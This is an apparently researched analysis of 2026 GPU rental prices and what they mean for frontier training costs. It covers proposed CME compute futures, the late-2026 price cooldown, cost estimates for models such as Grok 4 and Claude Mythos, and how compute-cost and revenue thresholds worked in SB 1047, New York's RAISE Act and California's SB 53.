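Financial companies wanted an agreed price partly so that people could bet on it or insure against changes in it. In September, *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) described major exchanges partnering with index companies for this purpose.

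CME Group, whose exchanges trade futures on crude oil and corn, announced the most concrete plan. It planned to start trading separate futures contracts for the H100 and B200 on October 5, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator for these markets, then extended its review past that date, and the futures were still a proposal in early December.

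Each contract would cover one month's rent for one GPU. The two sides would settle in cash, based on Silicon Data's index for that chip.

A developer that plans to rent 1,000 H100s for a month next spring could buy 1,000 contracts at $3 an hour. If the index has risen to $4 by then, the developer receives $1 per contract for each of the month's roughly 730 hours, or $730,000 in total, which covers the increase in its rent. If the index has fallen to $2, the developer owes $730,000 but saves the same amount on rent. Either way, the month costs about $2.2 million. A data-center owner could similarly sell the contracts to fix its income.

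Futures protect a developer only if its rent moves with the index. The price a company negotiates for a one-year contract could rise by 50 cents while the index barely changes, and the futures would then pay almost nothing. Hedging a year-long 10^26 run on 8,000 H100s would also take 96,000 monthly contracts, probably too many for a new market to absorb without moving the price. And a cash payment doesn't help a developer that can't find any chips in a shortage like that of early 2026.

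Futures may be more useful to lenders than to developers. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* says that banks have few good rental indexes and few ways to hedge against falling rents, so they lend mainly when a financially strong company guarantees the income. SemiAnalysis sells one of the indexes it recommends, but its point about guarantees is convincing, since hyperscalers can't back every project. If a neocloud could fix its future rents on an exchange, it might be able to borrow without a five-year contract from a large customer, and would then have more reason to rent to small customers.

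### Signs of easing since November

On November 24, SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown" in Nvidia chips. The clearest sign came from SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026 and rents out GPUs to Anthropic, Google and others. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post about these rentals, that SpaceX cut its price for smaller Blackwell clusters from $15.00–15.50 an hour to $10–12. That was about what its biggest customers already paid, so scarcity no longer forced small customers to pay extra.

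Anthropic has also reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below a market price of $6.53. Ornn's index had also fallen, by 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and by 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November.

SpaceX had its own reasons to cut prices first. Most of its leases are short, and its main customers can leave with 90 days' notice, so it can't count on current customers to pay for the chips after Nvidia's next generation arrives in 2027. Owners with five-year contracts have less need to cut prices.

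Some startups seem to have rented too much capacity. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say AI companies are quietly looking for others to take over part of it. Developers also sublet chips early in the year, but at that time renters were desperate for them. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. This resembles early 2024, when startups resold hours they had already paid for and rents fell for almost two years.

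The resemblance may be misleading, because the companies that publish price indexes report no fall in demand. Prices could still fall if supply is growing faster than demand. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. New American rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which could send some of that hardware to the United States. Anthropic may be replacing old chips with newer ones, in which case the returned H200s would be weak evidence about its total use of computing.

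Index companies have an interest in a busy market, and their customers may not yet have reported capacity they are trying to shed. The share of chips in use would be better evidence than the price. If it stays near 90% while rents fall, new supply is the likely cause, but if it drops, renters are probably cutting back.

Even after the price cuts, rents were far above their level in March. SpaceX's $5 for an H200 is almost two and a half times the $2.03 on Ornn's index in March. Ornn's prices have also fallen less since the autumn than they rose before that, and none of the three declines Parekh lists is for the H100.

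For a new developer, the length of the commitment may matter as much as the price. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilization SpaceX's 50,000 H200s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months. If SpaceX offered the developer the short notice period it gives Anthropic and Google, the developer could rent a cluster of that size without paying for a full year.

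## How far frontier runs outgrew the fall in price

Computing for the largest training runs grew much faster than GPU rental prices fell. Between 2023 and October 2025, the price of an H100-hour dropped 4.7-fold, from $8 to $1.70. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, reports that computing for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would use 25 times as much computing after two years, so its rental cost would have risen more than fivefold despite the lower hourly price.

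Natural logarithms show how many months of growth a fall in price cancels:

**months offset = 12 × ln(old price ÷ new price) ÷ ln(yearly growth in computing)**

The growth rate is uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year.

| Change in H100 price | Fourfold growth | Fivefold growth | Sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 to $1.70, 2023 peak to October 2025 | 13.4 months | 11.5 months | 10.4 months |
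| $2.98 to $1.70, one-year contracts only | 4.9 months | 4.2 months | 3.8 months |
| $8.00 to $3.08, 2023 peak to late November 2026 | 8.3 months | 7.1 months | 6.4 months |

On the most generous comparison, the fall in rental prices offset only about a year of growth in frontier runs. The middle row is the fairest because it compares prices for the same kind of contract. By that measure, the two-year fall offset about four months of growth.

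### The billion-dollar forecast

Training costs have grown more slowly than the computing power used because each new generation of chips does more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 if the developer was assumed to own the hardware, and 2.5-fold at cloud prices. When they excluded models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate, the growth rate under ownership was about threefold a year. Epoch AI now lists 3.5-fold a year on its dashboard but 2.4-fold on its page about training costs. The difference may be because the higher rate appears beside figures for language models since 2020, while the lower one covers large models of all kinds since 2016.

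Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their confidence interval for the growth rate, 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, gives a range of $560 million to $2.3 billion. They also cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. No public estimate supports that, and the estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is about $390 million.

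The best-documented test of the forecast is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much more training Grok 4 received. Its median estimate for renting those hours at $1.90 to $2.20 each is $490 million, and its estimate for owning the hardware, including 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, is the same. Renting usually costs about twice as much as owning, but low rents in 2025 had probably closed the gap.

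From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost grew about 2.9-fold a year, at the top of Cottier's range. But xAI's statements are often vague, and Epoch AI's figures for the model are hard to reconcile. Epoch estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Doing that in 246 million hours would require 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, far above the 41% that Meta achieved on 16,000 chips. Perhaps xAI did some of the training in 8-bit numbers, or one of the estimates is off. At 40% utilization, the same hours would produce 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

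### Guesses about the runs of 2026

Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. There are only guesses for later models. The table prices each estimate at late-2026 H100 rents and 40% utilization to show what a renter would pay for a run of that size, which differs from what the developer paid.

| Model | FLOP | Basis of the estimate | Rent at $3.08 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
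| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, by comparison with other models | $324 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, from xAI's statements | $1.08 billion |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 10^27 | Greenblatt, from Anthropic's total supply of chips | $2.16 billion |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess | $649 million |
| Anthropic's next large run (2027) | 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess | $3.24 billion |

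Epoch AI labels its Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's abilities, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as also calling his figure speculation. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, gave his numbers in a December comment on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

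Nesov was responding to a December 4 post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases far less, and that these included models that had pushed the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the post. According to backslashN, McCandlish's totals include post-training. Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, since McCandlish said only "most".

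Greenblatt's and Nesov's guesses may be about the same pretrained model. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in the figures that 机器之心 reproduces. If so, the two guesses for that model differ by more than a factor of three. At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, a 10^27 FLOP run would cost $980 million, so Greenblatt's figure would mean that Anthropic reached the billion-dollar forecast months early. Nesov's would put the cost at about $290 million, less than Grok 4's.

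Growth has also been uneven. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, probably because OpenAI had not yet learned to use much more post-training well and competition left it little time to try. Epoch AI expected the next flagship's run to be larger than GPT-4.5's. It also projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, up from one, Grok 3, in February 2025. That number looks high in light of McCandlish's statement.

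AI developers' computing bills have not fallen as final training runs have become smaller. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. A 10^26 FLOP run at late-2026 H100 rental prices would cost about 2% of that quarter's total.

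The largest training runs could not keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so if runs kept growing at the old rate, the share of new chips they need would double every year.

### The bill at late-2026 rents

In late November 2026, the H100 rented for $3.08 an hour and the B200 for $7.21, according to Silicon Data's indexes. The B200's dense 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization a 10^26 FLOP training run takes 30.9 million B200-hours, compared with 70.2 million H100-hours.

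| Run | H100 at $1.70, October 2025 | H100 at $3.08 | B200 at $7.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-size | $25 million | $45 million | $47 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $119 million | $216 million | $223 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.19 billion | $2.16 billion | $2.23 billion |

The table somewhat overstates the increase because the first column uses a one-year contract price and the others use indexes of mainly on-demand prices. By Ornn's ratio for one-year terms, $3.08 corresponds to a contract price of about $2.65, which is 11% below the typical contract price of late 2023. The 2026 shortage had therefore undone most of the fall in contract prices, while frontier runs had kept growing for three years.

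At these prices, renting a B200 instead of an H100 saves nothing on ordinary 16-bit training, because the B200 costs 2.34 times as much to rent and its peak speed is 2.28 times as high. Buyers have done better than renters. Epoch AI calculates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with most of the gain coming as Blackwell chips took over new orders. During a shortage, the owner of a Blackwell chip can keep that gain by charging more rent.

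Mixture-of-experts models are a likely exception. The GB200 trained DeepSeek-V3 2.85 times as fast as the H100 in the Megatron Core benchmark. A B200's peak speed is about 10% lower than a GB200's, but even if it trained 10% slower, it would still be cheaper than the H100 for training these models.

A 10^27 FLOP run would take 35,000 B200s for a year, or 143,000 for 90 days. With the usual 25% deposit, a newcomer would have to pay more than $550 million before starting the year-long run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could finish the same run in under three weeks.

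These totals may soon be out of date, since The Information reported falling rental prices and unsold servers in late November. Each 10% drop in the H100's rental price would cut the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run by about $22 million and a 10^27 FLOP run by about $216 million.

### What a longer commitment saves

Contract length changes the hourly price more than the choice of chip does. The table takes hourly prices from the contracts that Cape Fear Advisors collected and applies them to a 90-day, 10^26 run on 14,300 chips as fast as the B200.

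| Length of contract | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the hours used | Whole contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $9.50 | $293 million | $293 million |
| Three years | $4.80 | $148 million | $1.8 billion |
| Five years, lowest price | $2.30 | $71 million | $1.4 billion |
| Five years, highest price | $4.40 | $136 million | $2.8 billion |

A company that will need the chips for years can cut its hourly price by half or more by signing a long contract. A newcomer training only one model would still spend far less in total by renting just the hours it needs at the highest hourly price, unless it could resell the unused part of a long contract.

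The newcomer is also unlikely to get the lowest price, which Microsoft pays under a five-year contract with IREN. Microsoft will pay $48.3 million per megawatt over the five years, and the capacity costs IREN $43 million to $45 million per megawatt to build, which leaves very little for power, staff and interest. In exchange for the low price, IREN can borrow at about 7%, compared with 9% on loans for customers with weaker credit.

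IREN's recent contracts require customers to pay 45% to 55% of the cost of the GPUs in advance, compared with about a third for Microsoft. If the GPUs cost as much per megawatt as Microsoft's, the deposit on 14,300 chips would be roughly $390 million to $475 million, which is more than the total cost of the three-month rental in the table.

Contract length doesn't explain the whole price difference. The deals also involve different chips and customers, and CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google pays $11.46, although both contracts have a 90-day notice period. CoreWeave also renewed a contract for old A100s for three years at about its normal one-year rate.

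Estimates for a single chip avoid most of these problems and show a smaller discount. If $3.08 is the one-month price of an H100, Ornn's ratios imply that the GPU time for a 10^26 run would cost $186 million on a one-year contract, $147 million on a three-year contract and $129 million on a five-year contract.

### Less computation for the same ability

Frontier runs have grown, but better methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given test score, as DeepSeek-V3 showed in 2024. This helps a newcomer that wants a model of fixed ability rather than the largest one.

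The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han measured this for public methods in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took one openly published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

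That is much slower than the fourfold a year that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues cited in their analysis of DeepSeek. One reason may be that the experiments were tiny. A run of 10^19 FLOP takes a single H100 about seven hours, and a GPT-4-size run is two million times as large. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture of experts saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The experiments also cover only pretraining with published methods, so they exclude methods that leading labs keep secret.

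Even the slower rate of efficiency gains, 1.9-fold a year, was enough to offset the rise in rents. The H100 price in late November 2026 was 1.8 times the October 2025 low. Gains at the slower rate cancel that increase in about 11 months, and gains of fourfold a year do so in five. If the slower trend continued through 2026, a model of fixed ability cost about 9% less to train in late November 2026 than at the October 2025 low. At the faster rate, it cost 60% less.

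Progress inside the leading labs may be faster still. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which stayed at 0.279 for three versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. According to 机器之心, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability. He believes a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

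Loss figures can't be converted into a yearly saving without knowing how much computing each model took, and they don't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's o3 had a higher (worse) loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index, 149 to 137. The evaluation group METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but that their overall scores had not risen correspondingly faster.

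Nesov guesses that the methods introduced in 2026 cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third. If so, a model as good as Fable 5 would now take 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, and the H100 time would cost $216 million instead of $649 million. Only a developer that knew those methods could save that much. The 1.9-fold rate is the better guide for a newcomer that has to rely on published recipes and data.

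## Laws that used 10^26 FLOP and $100 million as thresholds

A training run of more than 10^26 FLOP can subject its developer to legal duties. Two US state bills covered such a run only if its computing also cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, so a developer's duties would have depended partly on GPU rental prices. California's governor vetoed one of the bills in 2024. New York enacted the other but then replaced its cost test with one based on the developer's revenue.

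### From an executive order to state law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced 10^26 operations into American policy as a temporary threshold in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reports had to cover training plans, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025 (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

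The European Union's AI Act set a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). A GPT-4-size run uses twice that much compute. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $12 million. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

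California's SB 1047 adopted the federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to the California State Senate page of the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, in early 2024, a system trained with that much compute "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". The bill did not yet use cost as a threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as models trained with less that developers expected to be about as capable as a 10^26 FLOP model would have been in 2024.

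In June Wiener amended the bill to cover a model only if it passed both the FLOP test and the $100 million test, and dropped the clause about similar capabilities. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered this the change that severely weakened the bill.

### What the two cost tests measured

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) prices the computing at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The first version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) uses "average published market prices" in the United States and counts only the final training run. Under both, the developer calculates the cost and must do so reasonably.

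Using market prices closed a loophole. A 10^26 FLOP run costs a company that owns its H100s about $81 million before electricity, but under either text the company would have had to price its GPU hours at market rental rates. A renter with an unusually good contract would also have had to use the average price.

SB 1047 also had a cost test for fine-tuning. A developer that fine-tuned a covered model fell under the bill if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million of computing. That much fine-tuning takes about 21 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, so it would cost more than $10 million at any price above 47 cents an hour. H100 rental prices have almost never been that low, so the $10 million condition would have made no practical difference.

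New York's lower limit was much more sensitive to rents. The first RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model using a larger one's output. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, however many FLOP it took. A distilled model that took as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3 would have cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour and been covered, but at $1.70 an hour it would have cost $4.7 million and been exempt. However, the law's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

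The fines in SB 1047 would also have depended on computing costs. In an August letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) described penalties of 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a 10^26 FLOP run at 40% utilization, the 10% fine would be $56 million at $8 per GPU-hour and $12 million at $1.70.

### A run that crosses the $100 million line

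A training run slightly larger than 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass the computing test, needs about 56 million GPU-hours on H100s at 50% utilization. The table shows whether SB 1047 would have covered this run if the bill had become law, ignoring the small yearly inflation adjustment to the dollar limit.

| Price when training starts | Per GPU-hour | Cost of the run | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 peak | $8.00 | $449 million | Yes |
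| One-year contract, second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $110 million | Yes |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $95 million | No |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $132 million | Yes |
| Silicon Data's index, late November 2026 | $3.08 | $173 million | Yes |

Three companies could have trained identical models within a year, and only the one that started in October 2025 would have been exempt. It would have stayed exempt even as rents rose during its run, because only the price at the start counted.

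The exemption depends on which price the developer uses, and the bill didn't settle which one was correct. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which includes hyperscalers' rates, was $2.84 in October 2025. At that price the run costs $160 million and the bill covers it. New York's wording would have made the exemption harder to claim, because sellers publish their on-demand rates but keep most contract prices private. Under California's wording, a developer could have argued that $1.70 was the fairer average because contracts make up most of the market.

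Utilization matters just as much. The run costs exactly $100 million at these prices:

| Speed of the H100s | Price at which the run costs $100 million |
|---|---|
| 30% utilization, 16-bit | $1.07 |
| 40% utilization, 16-bit | $1.42 |
| 50% utilization, 16-bit | $1.78 |
| 851 trillion FLOP per second, 8-bit | $3.06 |

The last row uses the speed that Patel and Nishball measured for Llama 3 405B in 8-bit training. A developer that matched that speed would have been exempt even at typical contract prices in late 2023. A run in 16-bit training at 40% utilization would have been covered even at the October low. The cost test would therefore have favored the most skilled engineering teams, which are probably also the most likely to build a dangerous model.

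Developers would also have had to predict their utilization, because many of SB 1047's duties applied before training began. At $1.70 an hour, a company that planned for 50% utilization but achieved less than about 48% would have crossed the $100 million threshold partway through the run.

Clark's calculation shows that a run of 10^26 FLOP could cost close to $100 million even in early 2024, and that the choice of chip alone could have determined whether the bill applied. For the H100, he assumed a price of $2 an hour and 40% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed, and got $69 million. Multiplying by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems raised this to $104 million. For the older A100, at an assumed 80 cents an hour, he got $119 million before any such allowance.

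### For and against a cost test

The main argument for the $100 million test was that it spared small developers. It did protect them somewhat, because a startup that couldn't spend $100 million on computing could ignore the bill unless it fine-tuned a covered model on a large scale. The test would also keep runs below $100 million exempt as chips improved and more companies could afford 10^26 FLOP.

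Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in early-stage AI startups, called the $100 million limit "largely meaningless" and wrote that even these startups routinely had training costs above it. Its evidence was weak. It pointed to companies that had raised well over $100 million, but a company can spend that money on many runs, salaries and serving customers. A single 10^26 FLOP run would have cost about $200 million in early 2024.

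A coalition of policy groups made a better objection in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024). It warned that computing costs fall so fast that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. In the example above, this would have happened between the spring and October of 2025. The coalition didn't foresee that the reverse could also happen, as it would have by March 2026. It also pointed out that the cost of a run is sometimes hard to state, and that regulators would have a reason to investigate companies' finances.

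The host of a16z's podcast *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* asked whether the bill's dollar limit made its FLOP limit obsolete. At 2024 prices, the FLOP limit mostly determined which models the bill covered, because almost any 16-bit training run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million. The dollar limit began to matter only when rents fell below $2 per GPU-hour or developers trained efficiently in 8-bit numbers.

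Starting in 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the FLOP threshold but not the dollar threshold, according to Inside Global Tech. If better methods had made much smaller runs dangerous, the agency could have lowered the FLOP threshold, but models that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been exempt.

### For and against a FLOP test

A FLOP limit doesn't change with GPU rental prices. A developer can calculate how many FLOP a planned run will use from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and the answer will be nearly the same whatever chips it rents. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, told reporters that computing was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have" for identifying dangerous models (ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*). Wiener defended 10^26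 as a clear way to exclude existing models, which developers had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities.

Outsiders find the number harder to check. Epoch AI's likely range for Claude Opus 4 includes values above and below the threshold, so even specialists can't know whether the model exceeds it unless Anthropic tells them.

The more serious objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research nonprofit, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using it this way. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told ABC News that the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) similarly warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense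 of security".

Events since then have supported the critics. According to McCandlish, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 stayed below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also list ways to make a model more capable without a large new training run, such as distillation, reusing or expanding an existing model, and using more computing when the model answers. Newer laws close one of these gaps by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original run.

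Aguirre accepted that the thresholds didn't capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. His argument is reasonable for a first filter that lawmakers revise often, but weaker for a limit that has stayed at 10^26 since 2023 while training methods have improved.

### The revenue test that replaced the cost test

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Newsom's veto. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a frontier model but has no cost test. Instead, it defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

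New York's RAISE Act still contained the computing-cost tests when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace them, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier article and adopts California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. It also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

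The revenue thresholds in these laws work differently from the cost threshold in SB 1047, which exempted any training run below $100 million. Under SB 53, a company below the revenue threshold that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must still publish basic information about it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

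The California legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a revenue test spares them more predictably than a cost test. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and that figure doesn't change with GPU rents. SB 53 also requires a state department to review the definitions every year, with a preference for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A revenue test is simple and can be applied before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because private companies don't usually publish their revenue.

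The revenue threshold's main weakness is that a company can have a lot of money and almost no revenue. A newcomer could raise $310 million, enough for the cheaper of the two 10^26 FLOP budgets at $2 an hour, and train a frontier model without becoming a large developer. A company with $500 million in sales from an unrelated business would face the full set of duties for the same model. The legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

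The federal government has since tried to measure danger more directly. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, calls for classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, and developers can choose whether to take part. These tests could identify a dangerous model however little it cost to train. But developers can't know the result before training, and outsiders can't check it because the tests are classified.
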